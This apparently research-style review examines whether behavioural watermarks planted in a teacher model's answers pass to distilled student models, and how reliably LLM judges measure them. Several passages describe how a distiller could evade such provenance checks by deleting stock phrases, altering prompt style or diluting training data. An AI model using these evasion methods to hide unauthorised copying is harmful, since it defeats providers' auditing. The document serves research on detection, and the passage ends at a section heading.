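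For the advisory marker, most of the disagreements seem to involve students that never trained on it. The judge used the advisory rubric on three training conditions: the advisory marker, ordinary answers, and ordinary answers to reworded questions. Yang and colleagues balanced the sample across conditions, so each should have supplied about 33 of the 100 answers. κ was 0.94 for students trained on the advisory marker, which means one disagreement in a group of that size. The other ten disagreements must then involve students trained on ordinary answers.

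If each group also split evenly by verdict, as the 16 answers above did, people would find conditional advice in roughly 10 to 13% of the unmarked students' answers, compared with the judge's 1% or so. They would find it in roughly 8 to 14% of the marked students' answers, close to the judge's 9%. These estimates rest on three or four overlooked sentences, too few to treat them as measured rates. But because the two ranges overlap, people might not see any difference between students trained on the advisory marker and students that were not.

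A provider, however, needs a judge that separates copies from other models, not necessarily one that agrees with people. The teacher's prompt suggested stock phrases such as "Worth noting", and a judge that counted these but not ordinary advice would separate the models better than a person who counted both. The results are consistent with the judge doing this, and the rubric's question about intent may have encouraged it. But natural advice counts under the rubric, so another judge model could follow it faithfully and reach much higher rates for unmarked models. An auditor would therefore have to run the same judge on the suspect and the comparison models instead of relying on published rates.

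Reliability also varied between model families. The Qwen students had the lowest κ for advice, at 0.64, but the highest for questions, at 0.94. Yang and colleagues think Qwen's normal prose overlaps more with the advisory phrases. One study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when it checked medical concepts (κ = 0.78), but κ fell to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

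### When the errors cancel

Yang and colleagues often report ratios, such as relative transfer, and argue that these survive a consistent error in the judge. Suppose that the judge finds the same fraction c of the markers in every model's answers and never flags an answer without one. If the true rates are τ_S for the student and τ_T for the teacher, then

(c × τ_S) / (c × τ_T) = τ_S / τ_T

A judge that finds only half the markers would halve both rates and leave the ratio correct. The same is true when comparing students trained on original data with those trained on reworded data.

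Any false positives break the argument. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write the judged rate as a straight line:

judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real markers that the judge finds, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked answers that it flags. The first FPR term adds the same amount to every model's measured rate, and dividing the student's rate by the teacher's doesn't remove it. For example, suppose the true rate is 90% for the teacher and 10% for the student, and the judge finds 90% of markers but also flags 5% of unmarked answers. The judge would report 81.5% and 13.5%, so relative transfer would appear to be 17% instead of 11%. This error is largest for students that have learned little of the habit.

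Subtracting one judged rate from another removes the constant, leaving the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, a quantity known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation requires a false positive rate of zero. They consider theirs small enough because the judge found markers in less than 2% of answers from each group of unmarked students. This is convincing for the question marker. The judge found no closing questions of the right kind in 1,683 answers from Gemma students trained on ordinary data, and in the human check it agreed perfectly with the raters on students trained that way.

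The assumption that the judge finds the same fraction of markers in every model is harder to defend. All 200 answers that people checked came from students, so nobody measured the judge's accuracy on the teacher. With the full question marker, the judge's verdict was "yes" for 90.93% of the teacher's answers. If those verdicts were right, it missed at most about 9% of the teacher's closing questions, compared with an estimated 27% of the students'. A judge that found 73% of the markers in the students and 91% in the teacher would make relative transfer look a fifth lower than it is. The loss of the 439 prompts has the opposite effect, and there is no good estimate of the size of either.

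Yang and colleagues also suggest that their κ values limit how large the shared error could be, though they mean the values from the evenly split sample, where the judge appeared to find about 90% of both markers.

### Correcting a judged rate

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the same correction works for an LLM judge. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model evaluations and add a confidence interval. It takes the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for TPR, and its specificity, which is 1 − FPR, and solves the straight-line equation for the true rate:

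true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and marks 30% of answers "yes". The numerator is 0.30 + 0.70 − 1 = 0, so the best estimate of the true rate is zero. False positives alone could account for every "yes". Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with a very large number of judged answers, about 200 human labels would be needed to bring the confidence interval in this example below ten percentage points.

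For the question rubric, the reweighted sample gives a sensitivity of about 73% and a specificity of about 98%. These turn the overall judged rate of 22.3% back into 28.7%, as they must, since they come from the same table. But applying them to the teacher's judged rate of 90.93% gives

(0.9093 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.73 + 0.98 − 1) = 1.25

or 125%, which is impossible. One correction cannot serve for the teacher and every student, because the judge's error rates are not the same for all of them.

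Lee and colleagues prefer this correction to several others because it stays valid when the marker is more common in one set of answers than another. The share of "no" verdicts that are wrong differs between such sets, because a judge with constant sensitivity gives more wrong "no" verdicts when nearly every answer has the marker. This probably explains part of the poor result for students trained on the full question marker. The correction still assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

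Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared correction can mislead when a judge's error rates differ between models. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was much better at judging Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09). Fiedler therefore wants researchers to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, before they use a shared correction.

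Researchers don't always have the labels to check whether a judge's error rates are the same for every group being compared. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers and corrected the judge's results using a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The labelled examples included no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, so the correction assumed that the error rates were the same for such pairs, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

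False positives are a particular problem when the rate being measured is very low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs daily to estimate how often users see forbidden content. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of its detections are false. The paper's rule of thumb is to correct the rate once the FPR exceeds about a tenth of that rate. On the reweighted figures, the advisory judge has an FPR of about 0.6%, which is more than a third of the 1.5% rate it found for Gemma students trained on ordinary answers. That baseline therefore needs correcting for false positives as well as for missed advice.

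No formula can correct a judged rate of zero when the judge misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch the judge found no failures, and without separate human labels nobody could put a limit on the true number.

People therefore need to label some answers from each model being compared. Fiedler got his steadiest results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the rate in a labelled sample of one model's answers. It then adjusts that rate according to how the judge's verdicts on the sample differ from its verdicts on the model's other answers. If the judge is poor, PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts little weight. The method still overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, putting it at about 14 points, but it got the direction right.

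The provider may not need an LLM judge to check a single suspect model. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With a fixed number of human labels, they got a more precise estimate by using the labels directly than by using them to correct any of the judges, although a corrected judge did better on an easier benchmark. Yang and colleagues needed a judge for 63 students, but an audit of one suspect would involve 561 answers, and a person checking for the question markers would have to read little more than the last sentence of each.

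## How much of the habit the student inherits

### From instruction to default

The teacher ends its answers with a question because its system prompt has an instruction to do so. The distiller stores only its own prompts and the teacher's answers, so the student learns to end with a question without any instruction.

This is a case of context distillation, a technique that developers normally use on purpose. A long prompt takes up room in the model's input and costs computation every time the model runs, so it can be worth training the prompt's effects into the weights. The term comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where the loss function is

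L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is a text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the new model with weights θ. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second probability distribution is from the first. The divergence is zero when the new model without the prompt gives every text the same probability as the original model with the prompt.

According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), that first prompt was fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. In 2022, Choi and colleagues distilled short prompts, including some that gave the model a persona, which is close to what a behavioural watermark does. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes the same method for detailed task instructions. The teacher answers from the full instructions, and the student learns to give the same answer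 from a minimal prompt.

In these projects the student could start as a copy of the teacher and learn from the teacher's probabilities. Someone who distils through an API usually starts with a different model and gets one sampled answer per prompt. Over many answers, training on samples has the same optimum as training on the probabilities, but a single answer shows only whether the teacher asked a question that time, not how likely it was to ask one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports better results when the student writes its own answers and learns from the prompted teacher's probabilities for them, but this isn't possible through an API that returns only text.

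Yang and colleagues trained their 63 students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. Because the correction is the product of two thin matrices, at the rank they used, 16, the correction to a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has only about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 4.2 million numbers in the matrix itself.

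### One student from the teacher's own family

Yang and colleagues first tested the full question marker under the conditions they thought most favourable. The teacher was a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, and the student was a model from the same family with 0.8 billion. They trained one student on marked answers and a control student on ordinary ones, using a single random seed. A short program then checked whether each answer ended in a question mark. It found that 450 of the marked student's 452 answers did (99.6%), compared with 23 of the control's 452 (5.1%).

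The habit clearly transferred, but 99.6% is a generous figure. The software always chose the most probable next token, so a closing question that was merely likely on each prompt could appear almost every time. The figure also covers only the 452 prompts on which both students' answers ended in sentence punctuation. Of the marked student's 1,000 original answers, 222 had no such ending, so between 450 and 776 closed with a question mark, compared with at most 46 of the control's. Even in the least favourable case, the gap is about 40 percentage points.

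### Three families and one teacher

In the main experiment, the teacher, Llama 3.3, did not belong to any of the students' three model families. Before this training, the students were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had the usual training as assistants. Yang and colleagues chose base models so that the students would not already have an assistant's habits. Each student went through its 3,009 training answers once.

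The table gives the judged rates, averaged over three seeds, with relative transfer in brackets. The rows for ordinary answers are the controls.

| Training data | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question marker | 90.93% | 80.87% (89%) | 73.56% (81%) | 41.08% (45%) |
| 20% question marker | 17.85% | 15.52% (87%) | 31.99% (179%) | 15.98% (90%) |
| Ordinary answers, checked for questions | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.65% | 1.67% |
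| 20% advisory marker | 17.05% | 11.71% (69%) | 6.66% (39%) | 7.38% (43%) |
| Ordinary answers, checked for advice | 1.20% | 1.49% | 1.49% | 1.78% |

The students clearly inherited the habit of asking a closing question. After training on about 537 marked answers, each seen once and scattered among 2,472 unmarked ones, students in all three model families asked one in at least 15% of their answers, compared with less than 2% for their controls.

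The results for the advisory marker are much less reliable. With the control rates subtracted from both the student's and the teacher's rates, Gemma acquired about 64% of the teacher's extra advice, OLMo 33% and Qwen 35%. Gemma's lead comes mostly from one training run, which reached 16.93% while the other two reached 8.91% and 9.27%. The judge also seems to have missed some advice in the controls, which makes the difference even less certain.

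Relative transfer also has a weakness, because it uses the teacher's rate on the training prompts, while the students answered held-out prompts. Yang and colleagues give two reasons to think that this matters little. First, the teacher's overall rate for the 20% question marker, 17.85%, is close to the share of training rows with the marked prompt, 19.34%. But both numbers come from the training data, so they don't show the teacher's rate on other prompts. Second, the Gemma and Qwen students' rates are also close to 17.85%. This argument assumes that those students copied the teacher faithfully, which is what relative transfer is supposed to measure.

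We can still bound the error. If the teacher had complied perfectly on the held-out prompts, its rate with the full marker would have been 100%, and relative transfer would fall to 81%, 74% and 41%. With the 20% question marker, the teacher's rate could not have been much above 19.5%. At that rate, OLMo's relative transfer would be 164% instead of 179%. The wrong denominator could therefore change the figures by some percentage points, but OLMo would still have asked questions more often than its teacher.

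### More marked answers, more questions

All three families asked more often when more of their training data was marked, which Yang and colleagues call a dose-response relationship. Going from the 20% marker to the full one raised the teacher's density about fivefold. Gemma's rate also rose about fivefold, but Qwen's rose 2.6 times and OLMo's 2.3 times. A provider that marked every answer would annoy its users, and the gain would depend heavily on which base model the distiller picked. The experiment tested only three densities (none, a fifth and all), so it cannot show whether the rate climbs steadily or jumps at some threshold.

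Yang and colleagues offer three possible reasons for Qwen's low rate with the full marker:

- Its pretraining may have given it assistant-like habits that compete with the new one.
- It is about a fifth smaller than the other two models.
- Its vocabulary may split a closing question into a different number of tokens, which changes how much the question counts in training.

No experiment distinguishes between the three reasons. The evidence offered for competing habits is that Qwen's controls asked questions most often, but a model that already asks questions occasionally might equally learn the habit more easily. All three reasons also suggest that Qwen should lag with the 20% question marker, but its relative transfer there was slightly higher than Gemma's.

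These explanations also fit poorly with the first experiment, in which the same Qwen base model picked up the habit almost perfectly from a Qwen teacher. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments also differed in how the software sampled answers and in what counted as the marker, but it suggests that the match between teacher and student matters. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found something similar when they trained three students of 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers from specially tuned teachers. A Qwen teacher passed on its attitude to risk to all three students, whereas a Mistral teacher's influence was weaker, and hardly visible in IBM's Granite.

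No model family learned every habit more readily than the others. Gemma learned the full question marker and the advisory marker best, while OLMo learned the 20% question marker best but the advisory marker worst.

### Why a fifth should remain about a fifth

The student cannot learn a general rule for the 20% markers from its training data. Some answers end in a question and others don't, but the difference depends on a system prompt that is missing from the data. The marked prompts were those on a fixed list. A student might memorise the list, but that would not help with new prompts.

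When the prompt does reveal the difference, even small students can learn it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, told an OLMo model to bring submarines into its answers on military topics and left the instruction out of the training data. A one-billion-parameter Gemma student, trained on the teacher's answers to both military and other prompts, mentioned submarines in 75.9% of its answers to military prompts and 1.7% of the rest. (Gemma mentioned them in 15.2% of its military answers before this training.)

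Without such a clue, the best strategy is to give the closing question the same probability, q, on every prompt. If a share ρ of the training answers end in a question, the average loss on this one decision is

−ρ ln q − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q = ρ. It would be high on marked answers if the student never asked, and on unmarked answers if it always asked. With ρ at 17.85%, the ideal student would learn to ask 17.85% of the time.

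Gemma and Qwen came close to the target rate of 17.85%, at 15.5% and 16.0%. OLMo asked a question in 32% of its answers, and its three training seeds all overshot the target, at 34.2%, 33.2% and 28.5%. Such an overshoot is easy to miss during training because it barely changes the loss. By the formula, a probability of 32% instead of 17.85% adds only 0.05 to the loss for a whole answer, or less than 0.0003 per token in a 200-token answer.

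The sampling settings make OLMo's result even stranger. The students answered at a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens more probable by raising the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/0.7. Suppose that a single token decides whether an answer stops or goes on to a question. A student that had learned the teacher's rate of 17.85% exactly would then ask in only about 10% of its answers. OLMo asked in 32%, so it would need to have learned a probability of about 37%. Gemma and Qwen would have learned 23 or 24%, which is also slightly above the teacher's rate. This estimate is rough because the probability surely varies between prompts, but it suggests that Gemma's and Qwen's near-match with the teacher may be partly chance.

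At a temperature of zero, a student that had learned the same 20% chance of asking a question on every prompt would never ask one, because stopping would be the more probable choice. An auditor looking for a 20% marker should therefore sample at a temperature above zero, if the suspect model's API allows it.

### Explaining the overshoot

Yang and colleagues hypothesise that a small student that cannot learn when to ask falls back on the average rate, as described above. In OLMo, they suggest, some further factor concentrates the LoRA correction too heavily on the tokens of the closing question, so the student asks it too often. They predict that overshooting will be greater in smaller students and at lower densities, and will shrink with longer training, but they have not set out to test these predictions.

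Their own data offer one check on density. OLMo's relative transfer was 179% with the 20% question marker and 81% with the full one, as the hypothesis predicts. But this result was nearly inevitable, because a student cannot ask questions in more than 100% of its answers. With a teacher at 90.93%, relative transfer therefore cannot exceed 110%.

Other results in the table fit this explanation less well. Qwen is the smallest of the three models and did not overshoot, though it differs from OLMo in much besides size. A more serious problem is that OLMo learned the advisory marker from the same 582 prompts, at almost the same density, but reached only 39% of the teacher's rate. Low density and limited capacity apply equally to both markers, so whatever inflated the rate of closing questions must involve closing questions in particular or how OLMo ends its answers.

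Yang and colleagues don't rule out a peculiarity of OLMo's tokenizer or pretraining. They note that the larger OLMo 2 models average the weights from several final training runs, while the one-billion-parameter version comes from a single run, which might make it easier to mould. They see a sign of this in the greater variation between its seeds, but the variation is greater only with the 20% question marker. With the full marker, Qwen's seeds varied more, and with the advisory marker, OLMo's varied least.

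A more mundane explanation is that the same training settings suited some of the three models better than others. All three had the same learning rate and a single pass through the data. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and stopping point for each student until the habit appeared about as often as in a reference model. One of their Gemma teachers mentioned submarines in 62.5% of its answers to military prompts, and an OLMo student trained on those answers did so in 72.6%, because the researchers were aiming for a reference rate of 77.5%. Their work therefore can't show whether students exaggerate a habit without such adjustments, but it does show that how often a student of this size repeats a habit depends on the training settings and can exceed the teacher's rate.

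### Whether students exaggerate in general

If small student models usually showed the habit more often than their teachers, a provider could have its model ask the planted question only rarely, annoy few users, and still see the habit often in copies. Yang and colleagues mention this possibility but say it depends on the result being replicated.

A few findings hint that students may exaggerate their teachers' habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at work on software problems, with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on records of its work. The student used the same range of actions but concentrated more on the common ones. The entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was 0.41 bits lower. Exaggeration would look like this, but the result comes from one pair of models. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports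 that students sometimes amplified a bias that remained in a teacher after an attempt to remove it. Those biases were misleading correlations in the training data, though, and a small model may rely on them because they are easier to learn than the real task. It is hard to apply that explanation to a habit such as ending with a question, which doesn't seem to be a shortcut to anything.

Most of the other evidence suggests that students copy a teacher's habits faithfully or incompletely. Tang and Yen made two versions of one Qwen teacher, which avoided harming people at a cost to their assigned objective 24.9% and 56.3% of the time, a gap of 31.4 percentage points. The gap between students trained on the two teachers' answers to science questions was 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 23.5 for Granite, and smaller still for Ministral, the third student model. The students therefore picked up at most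 88% of the difference between the teachers.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested directly whether a trait grows stronger as it passes from model to model. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers, and repeated this for several rounds. The trait usually persisted or faded. It grew in one series that began with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 new answers per round, but it nearly vanished with 26 starting examples. Another trait, a mystical and effusive tone, held steady with 250 or 1,000 answers per round. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of answers, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

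When a trait grew in these experiments, the quality of the writing generally collapsed, and the most superstitious model ended up writing little but emojis. Nothing in Yang and colleagues' published examples suggests that OLMo's questions came with a similar collapse. Roe and colleagues' students also started from the same model as their teachers, so the results may not apply to a student from another model family. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that, in a similar chain of copies, a planted fondness for owls dropped sharply at the first copy and then declined slowly over nine more.

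OLMo's 179% is a solid measurement, but it covers only one model with one marker, so it is a poor basis for planning. A provider planning for a 20% question marker would do better to assume that the student will show the teacher's average rate or a little less.

### Larger students and mixed training data

All 63 students were small and learned English answers from the same teacher through rank-16 LoRA. Yang and colleagues expect full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, to transfer more of the habit, and expect students that have already had assistant training to acquire less of it. Szablewski and colleagues combined these two conditions by fully fine-tuning assistant versions of Gemma and OLMo. Their students learned prompted habits easily, though with settings chosen for that purpose. Tang and Yen's students were seven or eight times larger than the 63. *Retrospective Distillation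 Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) shows that students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters reproduce sentence patterns typical of their own teacher, which nobody had planted. Evidently, the smallest models are not the only ones that inherit a teacher's manner. But none of these studies measured a planted closing question in a student as large as a commercial model.

The students trained only on the teacher's answers, which may be a greater difference from commercial practice. A company building a competitive model would mix those answers with human writing, its own data and perhaps the output of other models. The averaging argument suggests that if a tenth of the training answers came from the marked teacher, the 20% question marker would add about 1.8 percentage points to the student's ordinary rate, roughly as much as Qwen's controls showed with no marker. The full marker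 would add about nine points, which would still stand out.

The student may avoid this dilution if the prompts indicate which answers came from the marked teacher. For example, if the distiller used that teacher only for programming problems, the student could learn to ask the teacher's closing question only after programming problems. An auditor would then find little trace of the habit using a general set of prompts, and would have to test the kinds of task the suspected customer had sent.

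## Whether the student learns a phrase, a disposition or a hidden signal

When a student ends an answer by asking about the user's project, it may have learned a stock phrase and where to put it. It may instead have learned a general disposition to relate its answers to the user's situation, and the question is just one result. Or training may have left a statistical trace of the teacher in the student's weights, unrelated to what the text means.

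The difference matters because a distiller can search for a stock phrase and delete it. A disposition could also appear in wordings the distiller didn't think to delete. A hidden signal could remain after the distiller had removed every visible sign of the habit, but an auditor might not find it by counting questions.

### The argument from two unlike markers

Yang and colleagues favour the view that the student learns a disposition. They argue that a closing question and a sentence of advice share no pattern of words or syntax, only the function of fitting the answer to the user's situation. Students from all three model families picked up both kinds of marker. In the results, they write that imitation of surface patterns "cannot accommodate" this finding, but in the discussion they say only that the finding is hard to reconcile with surface imitation. They suggest that models learn the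 underlying conversational skill in pretraining and that distillation draws on it.

The conclusion does not follow, because no student was trained on both markers. If students copy any pattern that is frequent enough in their training data, each will reproduce the marker it was trained on, whether closing questions or advisory sentences, and this is what happened. The two markers don't need to have anything in common, since each student had to learn only one.

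The argument would be much stronger if training on one marker also increased the other. Yang and colleagues could check this with answers they already have. They applied the advisory rubric only to students trained on advisory or ordinary answers. The judge could also check for conditional advice in the 10,098 answers from the 18 students trained on closing questions (excluding those whose teacher received reworded prompts). It would have to check the teacher's marked answers too, in case the instruction to ask a question also made the teacher give more conditional advice. The reverse check would be less informative, because the advisory prompt forbids follow-up questions.

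A shared disposition also fits poorly with the differences between model families. OLMo overshot with the 20% question marker but did worst with the advisory one. If both habits came from one disposition, we would expect a model that readily learns to ask about the user's situation to learn to advise on it well too. Separately learned templates could easily produce this result. The advisory rates are too uncertain for the ranking to be strong evidence against a shared disposition, but it does not support one.

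### Stock phrases in the students' answers

Yang and colleagues print one advisory answer from each family, and all three repeat phrases from the teacher's system prompt. Gemma's combines "Worth noting" and "this approach is optimal for", and OLMo's uses "In practice, this works best when". Qwen, asked to put three words in alphabetical order, added "Worth noting: this comparison is based on the standard English alphabet".

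Qwen's sentence contains the phrase, but it explains how alphabetical order works and gives no advice for any particular user or purpose. The judge accepted it even though the rubric excludes sentences that merely state a fact.

The closing questions are more varied. An OLMo student that had explained two types of sentence asked, "What is the specific context or scenario in which you are analyzing" them. A Qwen student asked about the "intended application or context" for arranging the three words. Each question mentions the task in the prompt, so these students had not memorised a fixed string. But four of the five printed questions use the word "context" and all five begin with "What", so a template with a gap for the task would explain them. Filling the gap takes some skill, which the student presumably had from pretraining, but not a general interest in the user's circumstances.

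A handful of chosen examples can't rule out that the student learned a disposition. A student with one would probably express it in the words it had seen most often, and the teacher's instructions encouraged the stock phrases. The judge's rubric lists the same phrases, so the judge may recognise them more reliably than the same sort of advice in other words. The small human check did not settle whether the marked students give more conditional advice than their controls or have only learned to phrase advice differently.

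### Experiments that could decide

A direct test would withhold some of the wordings from training. If the teacher gave conditional advice in twenty different forms, for example, the researchers could remove every answer containing any of five chosen forms, train the student on the rest, and count those five forms in its answers. If the student had learned only the remaining fifteen phrases, it should use the missing five no more often than a control student does. It should use them more often if it had learned to give conditional advice, because it would have learned in pretraining that they serve the same purpose.

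A second control should be trained on the same fifteen phrases followed by irrelevant facts, because "worth noting" might make related phrases more likely only because they occur in similar texts. If only the students trained on real advice used the missing forms more often, the function of the sentence would be the better explanation.

Another test would change the situation, for example by having the user ask for three words in alphabetical order and explain that they are for a spelling worksheet. A student with a fixed template may still ask what the words are for. A student that relates its answers to the user's situation should ask about something else, such as the pupils' age. The teacher would have to answer the same prompts under its marked system prompt, since it may also ask a redundant question if told to ask one every time.

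Researchers could also train a student on English answers and test it in another language, where the English wording would help little. Yang and colleagues leave other languages to future work. A negative result would be hard to interpret with students this small, because some may write the second language too poorly to show the habit.

### Inherited style that nobody planted

Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that distillation preserves structure better than wording. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, older model, on answers from one of five larger models and tried to identify the teacher from the student's writing. They replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and took the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech. A simple classifier learned which teachers used which sequences and then guessed each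 student's teacher. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The text of the paper reports 67% accuracy on CommonsenseQA for these templates and 48% for sequences of up to four actual words. On the Alpaca instructions, it reports 48% for templates and 52% for words. The paper's results table has the same rankings but different figures, with templates at 69% and words at 56% on CommonsenseQA, and templates at 55% and words at 56% on Alpaca. Across all seven data sets in the table, the templates average about 60% and the word sequences about 54%.

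Sentence structure was usually a slightly better clue than wording, though wording was also well above chance. This result doesn't favour a disposition over a template, because "In practice, this works best when" is both a phrase and a sequence of parts of speech, and a student can reproduce both without having any attitude towards the user.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) develops the same approach. Its method, SCOUT, counts sequences of three to five parts of speech and averages them into a profile for each possible teacher. It then tests whether a student's answers are closer to one profile than the usual similarity between the candidates would predict. The test models included twelve public descendants of students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Other developers had trained these descendants further, using no more R1 answers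 for ten of them. SCOUT identified R1 from ten candidates for all twelve descendants, on each of four sets of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier identified R1 for nine of them on the mathematics prompts but only one on the conversational prompts.

Many of the patterns that SCOUT relies on come from stock phrases. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers. All ten of the most distinctive patterns for Qwen3 8B came from variants of "let me", and its students also wrote "First, let me" and "Let me try". Students of Llama 3.3 inherited its numbered "Step" headings. SCOUT does not use the words themselves, but a phrase repeated often enough produces a distinctive sequence of parts of speech.

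This sort of style remained detectable after reinforcement learning and preference training, which reward good answers without necessarily supplying another model's prose. But when the researchers trained 36 students on 800 answers from a second teacher, SCOUT identified the second teacher for 29 of them after 80 answers and for all 36 after 200. In a separate run, they trained 18 students on 1,000 new answers each. When they then removed the second teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT identified the first teacher for six students, no better than chance. Students evidently adopt a new teacher's style quickly, and an auditor can then fail to detect the old one. A planted question might fade in the same way, but the researchers leave watermarks to future work.

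### When word overlap fails

Simple comparisons of wording miss some inherited signals. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained student models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematical answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-OSS 120B. They kept the 19 students that improved on their base models. Word overlap identified the teacher for all of the Llama students, a third of the Qwen students and none of the GPT-OSS students.

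Their own method compares a student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, it measures how much more probable the student finds that teacher's answers than the earlier version did:

score = log p_student(answer) − log p_earlier(answer)

Here each log-probability is an average per token. Subtracting the earlier model's value corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. In a separate test with one small Qwen model, 32 training answers were enough. The method requires access to token probabilities and a suitable earlier version, so an auditor who can only read a suspect model's answers can't use it.

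A change in the teacher's instructions could hide this signal. Rawat and colleagues trained four more students on Llama's answers to mathematics problems, this time using a specialised prompt template that considerably alters Llama's style. Accuracy fell to two of the four students. It rose to three when they first showed each candidate teacher examples of the student's writing, so that the candidates would answer in a similar style.

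This result is encouraging for a provider that wants to plant a mark by prompting, because the template changed the teacher's manner so much that its students no longer resembled the teacher under its ordinary prompt. It also shows that an unplanted style is only loosely tied to a particular model, since a distiller can change it by writing unusual instructions.

Much of the inherited signal was in the reasoning that the teacher wrote before its answer. For seven public models trained on R1's output, Rawat and colleagues' method identified R1 every time from full text that included the reasoning, but never from final answers alone. This could make it harder to trace models whose providers hide the reasoning. A closing question can be checked without the reasoning, because it appears in the answer that customers receive.

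Students can also inherit details that carry almost no meaning. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's answers and measured how much less probability the students assigned to new o1 text when plain codes replaced those characters. After correction for the earlier model, the gap in average loss per token was between 0.057 and 0.073 for the four students, and at most 0.037 for nine comparison models. The preference for these characters passed from o1 to Gemma, Qwen and Llama students, even though it is not a conversational disposition.

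### Habits of action

The best evidence that students learn more than wording comes from agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from eight providers on customer-service tasks. Every model that cancels a flight must call the cancellation tool, so agreement on that call isn't evidence of where a model's habits came from. The researchers therefore counted a tool as optional if some successful models used it and others did not, and compared which optional tools each model used. They also measured how each model ordered its calls, such as whether it checked a record after changing it, and how it reused the results.

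They tested the combined score on a student whose teacher was known. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at work, and used DeepSeek-R1, which had not taught the student, for comparison.

| Similarity of the Qwen model to | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, by tool-use habits | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1, by tool-use habits | 0.64 | 0.59 |
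| Claude, by overall shape of the sequence of calls | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1, by overall shape of the sequence of calls | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The overall shape became more similar to both models, probably in part because the student got better at the tasks. The student's habits moved towards Claude's and away from R1's. Favourite phrases can't explain this, since the score doesn't depend on the wording of replies. But a tool call is also text, and a student can learn that one call usually follows another. The training records came from one of the two benchmarks, so the experiment does not show that the student would be equally careful with unfamiliar tools. The experiment also covers only one student and one teacher.

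Among the models from other companies, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was the most similar to Claude. It agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of optional tool choices, slightly more than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did (81.0%). In one exchange request, Claude and Kimi-K2 both first looked the customer up by e-mail address, while GPT-5 went straight to the name and postcode. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 inherited such habits, but they had no record of its training data, so this resemblance is only a correlation, unlike the result for the Qwen student.

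### Traits passed through unrelated data

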